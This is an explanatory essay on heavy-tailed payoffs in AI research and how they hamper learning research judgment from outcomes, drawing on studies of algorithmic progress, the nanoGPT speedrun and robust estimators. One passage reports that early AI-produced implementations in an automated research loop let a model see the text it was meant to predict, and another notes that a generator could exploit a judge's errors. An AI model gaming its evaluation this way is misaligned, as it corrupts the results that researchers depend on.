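# Heavy-tailed research payoffs and learning research judgment from rare breakthroughs

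## Research judgment, training on outcomes and heavy tails

Research judgment, which researchers often call research taste, is the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing before the work is done. Scientists use it when they choose a problem and whenever they decide whether a weak first result is a reason to stop. In machine learning, most ideas appear to yield little, while a few yield most of the value, such as a new model architecture or a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). This unevenness makes it harder to learn judgment from how earlier ideas turned out, particularly for AI systems that developers train on those outcomes.

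Published definitions of research judgment differ slightly in scope. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes choosing what to read. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "research judgment" to mean deciding what to try. All three separate choosing an idea from the skill of carrying it out. AI systems have so far taken over much more of the execution than of the choice of ideas.

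According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's staff use AI agents, its systems can now do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. These are the company's own measurements, but an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also suggests that people still set the priorities. METR looked at agents inside four frontier laboratories and, as Kanke reports, saw no sign that any laboratory left its research agenda or budget to them.

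OpenAI expects the tasks that take longest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If judgment is one of those tasks, faster coding and cheaper experiments can speed up research only to a limited extent, because someone still has to choose what the agents work on.

Current models do not look especially good at choosing experiments, although the tests are indirect. Kanke gave six frontier models seven recent language-processing papers and had each model propose small experiments in sets of five and rank each set. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' first choices matched those of three AI auditors more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the experiment each model had written down first.

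Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature available through the end of 2025, with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers about 18% as well as the papers matched one another. This measure is questionable because a great idea may be one that nobody else was pursuing. But in a blinded expert review, the proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so brilliant ideas that researchers overlooked probably don't explain the low figure.

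### Learning from outcomes

Those expert ratings are opinions about work that nobody has carried out. An outcome-trained learner is a model or person whose judgment comes from the measured results of ideas rather than from copying expert opinions. In each round of learning, an experiment tests an idea, and the measured result is used to update the learner to favour the kinds of ideas that did well.

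Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built this loop for research on language models. One model, the ideator, writes an idea in plain language. A second component turns the idea into changes to an existing codebase, sampling ten versions and revising any that do not fit. A scheduler finds free processors, and a worker runs the experiment and uploads the score. In one setting, the score is the loss (error in predicting text) of a small language model with 124 million parameters after 25 minutes of training. In the other, it is the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems after further training. A reward based on such a score is called an execution reward, because it comes from implementing the idea and running the experiment. Only the ideator is trained on it. Si and colleagues also had to lock down the evaluation,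 because several early implementations changed the small model so that it had access to the text it was supposed to predict.

The payoff of an idea is its value once someone has carried it out. The size of a payoff depends on the scale used to measure it, so a claim that payoffs are uneven needs to specify the scale. For example, the best recipe that Si and colleagues' search found for the small language model cut the time to reach a fixed loss by 45%, from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the same recipe beat the baseline by less than 4% on the scale used as the reward, which was one divided by the loss.

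A learner trained on outcomes can be a judge, which scores or compares ideas it is given, or a generator, which proposes its own. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and count both abilities as parts of taste, though they trained their models on citation counts, not experiments.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and matched each pair with a research goal. They fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters to predict which method in a pair had scored higher. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Every method in the data had done well enough for somebody to report it, so the test probably leaves out most of the ideas that failed.

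A judge can also decide which experiments an agent runs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes language models that predict experimental results for this purpose. When given records of earlier experiments in the same setting, these models raised the best gain found under a fixed selection budget by 15.8%. Such records take a lot of computing time to produce. The study's roughly 2,600 records represent more than 171,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 65 hours each.

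A common way to train generators is reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, a program or another model gives it a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. This method suits research, where no correct answers are available, because it doesn't need them for training.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one widely used version. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four ideas earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The mean is 1 and the scores are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6, so training pushes the model towards the fourth idea and away from the first two. If all four had earned the same reward, every score would be zero and training would not favour any of them. The usual aim is to raise the mean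 reward over all attempts, which is called an average-reward objective.

Lin and colleagues calculated what it would cost to train a generator this way on real results alone. A hundred updates, each with 32 starting points and 8 proposals per starting point, require 25,600 experiments. Each experiment takes about 45 processor-hours on B200s, enough to train a model of 486 million parameters, so the total is 1,152,000 processor-hours, or more than 16 million US dollars. They therefore replaced most of the real experiments with a judge, a frozen language model that predicted the gains, and periodically tested some of its highest-rated proposals to correct it. The risk is that the generator could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

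### Heavy tails

A distribution of payoffs has a heavy tail when very large values are common enough that a few of them make up much of the total. The simplest model is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who applied it to wealth. Every payoff is at least some minimum $x_m$, and the chance that a payoff $X$ exceeds a value $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

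The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Raising a payoff threshold tenfold makes payoffs above it a thousand times rarer at α = 3, but only about 32 times rarer at α = 1.5.

The share of the total that comes from the top fraction $p$ of ideas follows in two steps. The top fraction begins at the payoff $x = x_m\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. Adding up all payoffs above that point and dividing by the grand total gives $(x/x_m)^{1-\alpha}$, and substituting for $x$ yields, for any α above 1,

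$$\text{top share} = p^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

The top 1% of ideas account for about 22% of the total payoff at α = 1.5 and 5% at α = 3. The rule that a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth corresponds to α ≈ 1.16, according to a formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025). *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses α for the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index, so its value of 2.1 for wealth is a tail index of 1.1.

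The mean of a Pareto distribution exists only when α is above 1, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) only when α is above 2. At α = 1.5, the average payoff is therefore finite, at three times the minimum, while the variance is infinite. Real payoffs presumably have some ceiling, so their variance is finite, but the observed spread tends to keep growing as more results come in. Payoffs above any given threshold, however high, also average α/(α−1) times that threshold, which is three times at α = 1.5, so the biggest success so far is a poor guide to how big successes can get.

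The other common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows the normal bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It tends to arise when a payoff is the product of many independent factors. Here a larger σ means more concentration at the top:

$$\text{top share} = \Phi(\sigma - z),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is the normal quantile at $1-p$, about 2.33 for the top 1%. The reasoning is short. Weighting each payoff by its size shifts the bell curve of the logarithms upward by σ² and leaves its width alone, so a cut-off that lay $z$ standard deviations above the old centre lies only $z-\sigma$ above the new one. The top 1% account for about 9% of the total at σ = 1 and 37% at σ = 2. The mean and the variance exist for every σ.

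| Distribution of payoffs | Share from the top 1% | Mean divided by median | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 4.0 | infinite |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 1.9 | infinite |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 5% | 1.2 | finite |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.0 | finite |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 1.6 | finite |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 7.4 | finite |

Heavy-tailed payoffs are not necessarily concentrated in a few large successes. Mathematicians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail thins out more slowly than an exponential one. Every lognormal meets this definition, even one with σ = 0.1, where the top 1% account for barely more than 1% of the total. A Pareto with α = 3 also qualifies, yet its top 1% account for 4.6% of the total, compared with 5.6% for an exponential distribution. Its share is larger only further out, around the top 0.1%. Payoffs can also be highly concentrated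 when the variance is finite. The lognormal with σ = 2 has finite variance, but its top 1% account for a larger share of the total than the top 1% of a Pareto with α = 1.5. The share of the total that comes from the top 1% or 0.1% is therefore a more useful description than the label, and it depends on α or σ.

### A safe idea and a bold idea

In a much simpler example, a safe idea always has a payoff of 1, while a bold idea has a payoff of 200 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The bold idea's mean payoff is 0.01 × 200 = 2, twice that of the safe idea. A laboratory that could test many thousands of ideas and cared only about the total payoff should choose the bold ones. Yet 99% of bold ideas do worse than the safe one, and the standard deviation of a bold idea's payoff is about 20, ten times its mean.

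This is only a simple stand-in for a heavy tail. The variance is finite (396) and all successes are the same size, so a learner that has seen one success knows how large the others will be. With a Pareto payoff, the next success might be far larger than the last. Real ideas also aren't labeled "safe" or "bold", and most lie somewhere in between.

When payoffs are heavy-tailed, a learner trained on outcomes gets noisy estimates of what a kind of idea is worth and has few successes to learn from. Its training also tilts it towards safe, incremental ideas, even where bold ones are worth more on average.

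## How unevenly research payoffs are spread

How much a heavy tail hampers a learner depends on how heavy it is, but nobody seems to have measured the payoffs of a representative sample of AI research ideas. The partial evidence available comes from experiments that re-run well-known innovations in language modelling, statistical estimates from published models, and the records of a public speed contest. Estimates of how concentrated progress has been differ across these sources, partly because they use different scales to measure payoffs.

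### Re-running the innovations

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. An innovation that halves the compute has a gain of 2×.

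They began with ablations, which change one component of a model and leave the rest alone. The model was a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where each layer normalises its values to keep them in a steady range. Replacing plain gradient descent with a modern optimizer gave 1.67×. Rotary encodings, which represent the position of each word, gave 1.44× over the original scheme, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

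The picture changed when they compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ that each architecture reached with compute $C$:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-b}.$$

Here 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss for any model. The exponent $b$ was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain grows as $C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in $C$. The gain was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. An old-style Transformer, without four of the later improvements, had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so those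 improvements seem to give roughly the same factor at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale, this time by calculation. It comes from changing how developers divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put most of it into the model, while the "Chinchilla" rule of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) increases model size and training text equally. Switching to the newer rule helps more as the compute budget grows.

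At a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, all the innovations together give an extrapolated gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 352×, the Chinchilla rebalancing for 3.7×, and everything else for about 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total are usually calculated from their logarithms, which add. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the log gain and Chinchilla for 16%, or 88% together.

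That is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer run used around 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual rule of thumb, nearly five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. The calculation assumes that both fitted curves hold over that distance, that the factors for the smaller improvements stay the same, and that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then the Chinchilla one. It also takes from other papers a 2× gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Few people have tuned large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

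Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of the slopes by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. Even with the curve fixed to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and Chinchilla together accounted for most of the log gain throughout. The 352× figure is therefore very uncertain, but the claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because the growth is visible within the range of the experiments.

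### A fifth or nearly three quarters

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gave the Transformer a much smaller share. They fitted a statistical model to the reported performance of about 230 language models and estimated that better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. They estimated the Transformer's contribution at 7.2×, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2× is about 20% of the total gain, and the ends of the interval would be about 12% and 38%.

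Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60× gain from the Transformer to Ho and colleagues, but the 20% share is based on a 7× gain. The 60× probably comes from a 61× figure in Ho and colleagues' paper, which they cite from Hernandez and Brown's earlier comparison of a 2017 Transformer with a 2014 model on English–French translation. Using 60× would have given the Transformer about 41% of the log gain and made the two papers look much closer than they are.

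| Transformer's gain | Total gain | Transformer's share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| 352× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3,360× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 72% |
| 352× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 22,000× (Ho and colleagues) | 59% |
| 7.2× (Ho and colleagues) | 3,360× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 24% |
| 7.2× (Ho and colleagues) | 22,000× (Ho and colleagues) | 20% |

Swapping the totals changes the shares only moderately, so most of the disagreement is about the Transformer's own multiplier. One reason for this disagreement is compute scale. Ho and colleagues' equation gives every architecture the same scaling exponents and lets the Transformer lower the reducible part of the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimate at 4.6%. The gain therefore hardly grows with compute, rising from 6.6× at 10²² operations to 7.2× at 10²⁵. If the Transformer's real advantage widens with scale, the equation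 has no term for the widening and may attribute it to something else, such as the growth in compute. Ho and colleagues warn that new algorithms and larger budgets tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The two studies also compared the Transformer with different models. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Ho and colleagues used 127 models of many kinds, including more recent alternatives such as state space models, and the Transformer's gain is smaller when measured against stronger models.

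Ho and colleagues acknowledge that controlled experiments are the better way to judge a single innovation, but the experiments here are tiny and the headline figure lies far outside their range. Even the lower estimate is large for one idea. A gain of 7.2× is several times that of any component in the ablations, and 20% of the log gain equals nearly two years of progress for the whole field.

### Multipliers and logarithms

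Both shares are on a log scale, which makes the tail look thinner. Suppose that compute gains follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. The chance that the logarithm of a gain $X$ exceeds $y$ is then

$$P(\ln X > y) = P(X > e^{y}) = e^{-\alpha y}.$$

The logarithms of the multipliers follow an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. At α = 1.5, the top 1% of ideas account for 22% of the sum of the multipliers but only 5.6% of the sum of their logarithms, a share that is the same for every α.

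Logarithms suit a historian of the field because they give each innovation the same credit whatever the order of discovery. A laboratory that pays for compute may care more about the amount saved, which depends heavily on the order. Suppose a training run would need 3,360 units of compute with none of the innovations. If the Transformer comes first, it reduces this to about 9.5 units and accounts for 99.7% of the total savings. If it comes last, the other improvements have already reduced the compute to 352 units, and the Transformer saves only 351, or about 10% of the total. Its share of the log gain is 72% in both cases. One standard compromise, the Shapley value, averages the savings over the possible orders and gives the Transformer 55%.

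The same choice arises in setting a reward. A 352× idea earns 176 times as much reward as a 2× idea if the reward is the multiplier, but only about 8.5 times as much if the reward is the multiplier's logarithm.

### Patents and citations

Outside AI, researchers have larger samples, some with payoffs in money. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examines eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% of each set captured between 48% and 93% of its total returns. Those shares would imply a tail index between about 1.5 and 1.03 if returns followed a Pareto distribution throughout, or a σ between about 1.2 and 2.8 if they were lognormal.

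Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited*, estimated the tail index for two measures of a patent's importance. The index was about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and about 3 to 5 for citations from later patents. When the index is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the average return in a sample tends to keep rising as patents are added. An index above 3 means that the top 1% of patents hold only a few per cent of the total.

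Citations to scientific papers seem to lie in between. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts the exponent of their density at about 3, which is a tail index of about 2. If money is a fair guide to value, citation counts understate how unevenly value is spread. Models that learn taste from citations, like those of Tong and colleagues, would then be training on a less heavy-tailed distribution than that of research value.

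Some evidence also suggests that payoffs vary more for bold work than for conventional work. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, review research that identifies novel papers by the unusual combinations of journals they cite. Wang and colleagues found that such papers had a higher mean and variance in citations, and were more likely both to become highly cited and to attract few or no citations. But Foster and colleagues, who studied previously unexplored chemical relationships, found that failures were common enough to make the expected reward small, so a researcher might do better on a safer path. Higher variance alone therefore doesn't justify pursuing bold ideas. Their mean payoff must also be higher, and whether it is seems to depend on the field and on how one defines a bold idea.

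### Power law or lognormal

It would be useful to know whether research payoffs follow a power law, such as the Pareto, or a lognormal distribution. The two can look nearly the same in the data but imply very different things about successes nobody has seen yet.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the chance of exceeding a payoff falls along a straight line for a Pareto distribution, with slope −α. For a lognormal the line bends downward, but slowly. Its local slope corresponds to a tail index of

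$$\alpha(x) = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma\,[1-\Phi(z)]}, \qquad z = \frac{\ln x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where φ is the density of the normal curve and Φ its cumulative distribution. At σ = 2 this local index is 1.33 at the threshold for the top 1% of ideas and 1.68 at the threshold for the top 0.1%. To tell the two distributions apart, one has to detect that drift of 0.35. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of observations in the tail, so with ten observations it is nearly 0.5, more than the drift itself. And getting ten observations in the top 0.1% takes about 10,000 ideas.

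Suppose a Pareto tail matches this lognormal in height and slope at the top 1%. The one-in-a-thousand payoff is then 5.6 times the top-1% threshold under the Pareto and 4.6 times under the lognormal. The one-in-a-million payoff is about 1,000 times the threshold under the Pareto and 128 times under the lognormal. It is hard to tell the two distributions apart with a sample of a few thousand ideas, even though their one-in-a-million payoffs differ by a factor of about eight.

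In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) fitted power laws to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow one. They tested whether each fit was plausible and compared it with alternatives such as the lognormal. They found truly convincing support for a power law only in the frequencies of words in English text. AI research has produced far fewer innovations on the scale of the Transformer than any of these tests would need, so the data can't support a precise estimate of its tail index.

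### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best case against concentrated payoffs comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. The contest started from a 124-million-parameter Transformer that took 45 minutes to train. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

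*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early records with their times, so each step's contribution can be calculated. The first 20 improvements cut training time by a factor of 15.3. The largest step was a 1.47× speedup, and the median was about 1.09×. The four largest steps account for half of the log gain, and the largest alone for 14%. This is uneven, but much less so than an account in which one architecture supplies 72% of the gain.

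Later gains were smaller still. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant describes 16 changes that helped take the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By rough estimates, each change saved between half a second and 4 seconds. *Aster* (2026) lists speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% from three AI systems that set records.

METR also classified the records by how obvious the idea was. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise to adapt, together supplied about 21× of the 31×, so a learner who strongly preferred safe ideas would have done very well in this contest. If the contributions multiply, shallow and moderate changes account for 89% of the log gain, almost exactly the share Gundlach and colleagues attribute to their two big innovations.

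Some of these gains also carried over to larger models. Jordan scaled an early version of the code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the larger GPT-2's score on a reasoning benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for the baseline. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, says the cost of training GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years. He credits many of the latest improvements to the speedrun, though the 600-fold drop also reflects cheaper and faster hardware.

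But the contest could hardly have produced an advance as large as the Transformer, since it began with a Transformer. It shows what happens between architectural changes, when many people refine a design that already works. Its small scale also hides gains that grow with compute. METR rates Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun, as a breakthrough because developers later used it in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In the record table, Muon's first appearance cut the time by a factor of only 1.26, less than the 1.43 from switching to a newly released software library for attention.

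The records also leave out failures. METR points out that nobody knows how many ideas the contestants tried and dropped. Prime Intellect, a company that ran AI agents on a version of the contest, released the logs of about 10,000 runs. Many of those runs varied the same settings rather than testing separate ideas, but the number suggests how much work can lie behind a short list of records. When failures are counted, most attempts are worth nothing, even in a history of modest gains.

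### Dividing the credit

All of these figures depend on treating an innovation as one thing with one payoff. The largest step in the early speedrun, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, combined four changes, and the record table doesn't show how much each contributed. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) assigns each record to a single category, which can be arbitrary. It lists the first improvement only under "Embeddings", although that improvement tuned the learning rate as well as introducing rotary embeddings.

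Testing the components separately doesn't solve the problem, because they interact. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their ablations, they got a combined gain of 3.55× for the four later improvements to the Transformer. The measured gain was 1.33×, or 2.7× when comparing individual training curves instead of fitted ones. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test exaggerates the engine's contribution to the car's progress.

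Breakthroughs also build on earlier ideas. The Transformer relied on attention, which translation models already used alongside recurrent networks. Muon depends on a fast matrix calculation called a Newton–Schulz iteration. Jordan traces the use of this calculation in optimizers to a paper by Bernstein and Newhouse, one of whom sent Jordan's group an early draft. He writes that the more obvious method would have made Muon too slow to be useful. Other details of Muon came from an earlier speed contest on image recognition.

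Sharing credit for a breakthrough with the earlier ideas it combined would make research payoffs look less concentrated. Those ideas might be no easier to recognise at the time, because much of their value appeared only after someone else had combined them. A learner trained on outcomes could rate such an idea as modest or failed if it scored the idea on its own first result.

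## Estimating the worth of a kind of idea from few trials

A learner that chooses among kinds of ideas, such as new optimizers or changes to attention, needs to estimate what each kind is worth on average. The obvious estimate is the sample mean, the total payoff of the ideas of that kind tried so far divided by their number. It is right on average whenever the true mean is finite. But when rare successes account for most of the value, it can stay far from the true mean even after very many trials.

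### Fifty failures

In the earlier example, a bold idea pays 200 with probability 1%, and a safe idea always pays 1. The chance that 50 bold trials contain no success is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605.$$

So the estimate is zero about 60% of the time, and the better kind of idea looks worthless. One success, which happens 31% of the time, gives an estimate of 4, and two or more successes give at least 8. No sample of 50 can give the true mean of 2, because every possible estimate is a multiple of 4.

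The standard error, which measures the typical error of a sample mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials $n$. With success probability $p$ and payoff $c$, the mean is $pc$ and the standard deviation is $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The standard error as a fraction of the mean is therefore

$$\frac{c\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{pc\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}.$$

Setting this to 10% gives $n = 0.99/(0.01 \times 0.1^2) = 9{,}900$ trials, about 99 of which would be expected to succeed. The payoff $c$ cancels, so the number of trials depends only on how rare successes are. At the cost per experiment that Lin and colleagues calculated for their language-model research, estimating the worth of one kind of idea this precisely would cost more than 6 million dollars.

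Ranking the two kinds of idea is easier than estimating the worth of the bold kind. After 1,000 trials, the sample mean puts the bold ideas ahead of the safe ones about 93% of the time, but that is still 20 times as many trials as in the sample of 50.

A better statistical method can't do much about this. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove a limit on every possible estimator with an example much like the bold idea. One distribution has the value $c$ with a small probability, and the other has the value $-c$ with the same probability. Both are zero otherwise, so a sample of zeros could come from either, and any estimator has to give the same answer for both. Fifty zeros likewise fit a kind of idea worth nothing, a kind worth 2 and a kind whose rare successes are worth a million. At the usual 95% level, they rule out only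 success rates above about 5.8%, and they don't show how large a success would be.

### Infinite variance

The bold idea's payoff has a large but finite variance, so quadrupling the number of trials halves the standard error. If payoffs instead follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index α between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error of the sample mean shrinks more slowly.

The reason is that one payoff dominates the error. Among $n$ payoffs, the largest is typically near the value that one payoff in $n$ exceeds, which is $x_m n^{1/\alpha}$. For α below 2, the error in the sum of the payoffs is of the same order as this single largest one. Dividing by $n$ gives the error of the mean:

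$$\text{error} \sim \frac{n^{1/\alpha}}{n} = n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ times as much data. At α = 1.5 that is 8 times, at α = 1.3 about 20 times, and at α = 1.16, the value that gives the 80/20 rule, about 150 times.

Averaging a small sample reduces error less than this formula suggests. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how quickly the average absolute error of the mean shrinks in finite samples. By his figures for α = 1.5, averaging 100 payoffs leaves about 29% of the error of a single payoff. The limiting formula gives 22%, and the figure for normally distributed payoffs is 10%.

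Taleb's table of convergence rates implies that a Pareto with α = 3, which has finite variance, needs about 60 observations to match the stability of 30 normal ones. Taleb also writes that it needs 543, but that is too many, because in the table the Pareto's error at 100 observations is already smaller than the error of 30 normal ones. At α = 1.5 the same comparison takes several hundred. Having few trials becomes a serious problem when the variance is infinite, or when it is finite but huge compared with the mean, as it is for the bold idea.

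The errors are also lopsided. At α = 1.5, 81% of individual payoffs lie below the mean, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the share at 92% for an 80/20 power law. Most samples miss the very large payoffs and so underestimate the mean. The few that contain one overestimate it by a lot, so the errors balance out on average.

This lopsidedness does not disappear with more data. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) restates a classical result of Gnedenko and Kolmogorov that the error of the sample mean, suitably rescaled, approaches a stable distribution when the variance is infinite. If only the upper tail is heavy, this distribution is entirely skewed to the right, and a draw from it falls below its mean with probability 1/α. At α = 1.5, the sample mean is therefore too low about two thirds of the time, even in very large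 samples. A learner that compares kinds of ideas by their sample means will usually underrate the heavy-tailed ones.

### Judging research over a limited period

The physicist Didier Sornette applies this reasoning to research funding. He told Buchanan in *In search of the black swans* that assessments over a finite time "will include only a few major discoveries and hence be highly unreliable". He thinks this holds even when research pays off in the long run.

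The argument comes from a model in Sornette and Zajdenweber's *Economic returns of research*. A country spends a fixed fraction of its national product on research each year, and the year's return is a random draw from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.3. In one version, the country spends 1% and research adds roughly 1% a year to growth on average, yet the distribution implies that the return falls short of the spending in about 59% of years. In a simulation of ten thousand years with less productive research, the average return was about four thirds of the spending, but the cumulative gain still fell over some long stretches. Someone who assessed the programme during one of those stretches would have wrongly concluded from good data that the research was not worth the money.

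The weak point is the tail index of 1.3, which they took from the box-office revenues of successful films because they had no comparable data on research. Films are an odd substitute, but 1.3 isn't extreme compared with the index of 0.6 to 1 that Silverberg and Verspagen found for financial returns on patents. Scherer and Harhoff reached a similar conclusion from data on actual innovations. They found that a portfolio's returns vary substantially even when it contains many projects, and they argue that policymakers should not rate a programme lower because it has many failures.

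The argument applies most directly to total returns. It may still be possible to learn from other evidence about the same research, such as whether an experiment's results matched its designers' predictions.

### Robust estimators

Because the sample mean is occasionally far off, statisticians have developed estimators that are less sensitive to very large values. If the data are known only to have a finite standard deviation σ, the mean of n samples is guaranteed to be within $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ of the true mean, except with probability δ. For normally distributed data, the margin is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/n}$. At δ = 0.1%, the general margin is about eight times as wide.

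*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) compares three alternatives. The guarantees for these alternatives depend on the payoff's moment of order $1+\varepsilon$, which is the average of $|X|^{1+\varepsilon}$, where $X$ is the payoff and $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\varepsilon = 1$, a finite moment means finite variance. For a Pareto distribution with shape parameter $\alpha$, the moment is finite only if $1+\varepsilon$ is less than $\alpha$.

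The truncated mean counts every payoff above a cutoff as zero and then averages as usual. In Bubeck and colleagues' version the cutoff for the $t$-th trial is

$$\left(\frac{ut}{\log(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the moment that the user has to know in advance. The cutoff rises with $t$, so large payoffs count once enough trials have come in. For the bold idea, with finite variance, $u$ = 400 and δ = 5%, the cutoff doesn't reach 200 until the 300th trial. Any success before then counts as a failure.

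Median-of-means splits the trials into $k$ blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages, so one enormous payoff can spoil only one block. It uses about $8\log(1/\delta)$ blocks, or 24 at δ = 5%. The guarantee requires a finite moment of order $1+\varepsilon$ around the mean. But if most blocks of bold ideas contain no success, the median is zero. A block needs 69 trials before it is more likely than not to contain a success, so with 24 blocks the estimate usually stays at zero until about 1,700 trials.

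Catoni's estimator, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, starts from the fact that the sample mean is the value $y$ at which the differences $X_i - y$ add up to zero. It applies a slowly growing function ψ to those differences and solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(a(X_i-y)\big)=0,\qquad \psi(x)=\log\left(1+x+\frac{x^2}{2}\right)\ \text{for } x\ge 0,$$

with $\psi(-x)=-\psi(x)$. The scale $a$ depends on the sample size, the confidence level and an upper bound on the variance. Small differences count almost in full, while large ones count roughly as their logarithm. This estimator needs a finite variance, but its guarantee has better constants than that of median-of-means.

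The table applies each method, at δ = 5%, to 50 bold trials that happen to contain one success. The true mean is 2.

| Estimator | Moment condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | Finite variance for the guarantee above | 4 |
| Truncated mean | Finite moment of order 1 + ε, with a known bound | 0 |
| Median-of-means | Finite central moment of order 1 + ε | 0 |
| Catoni's estimator | Finite variance, with a known bound | 2.8 |

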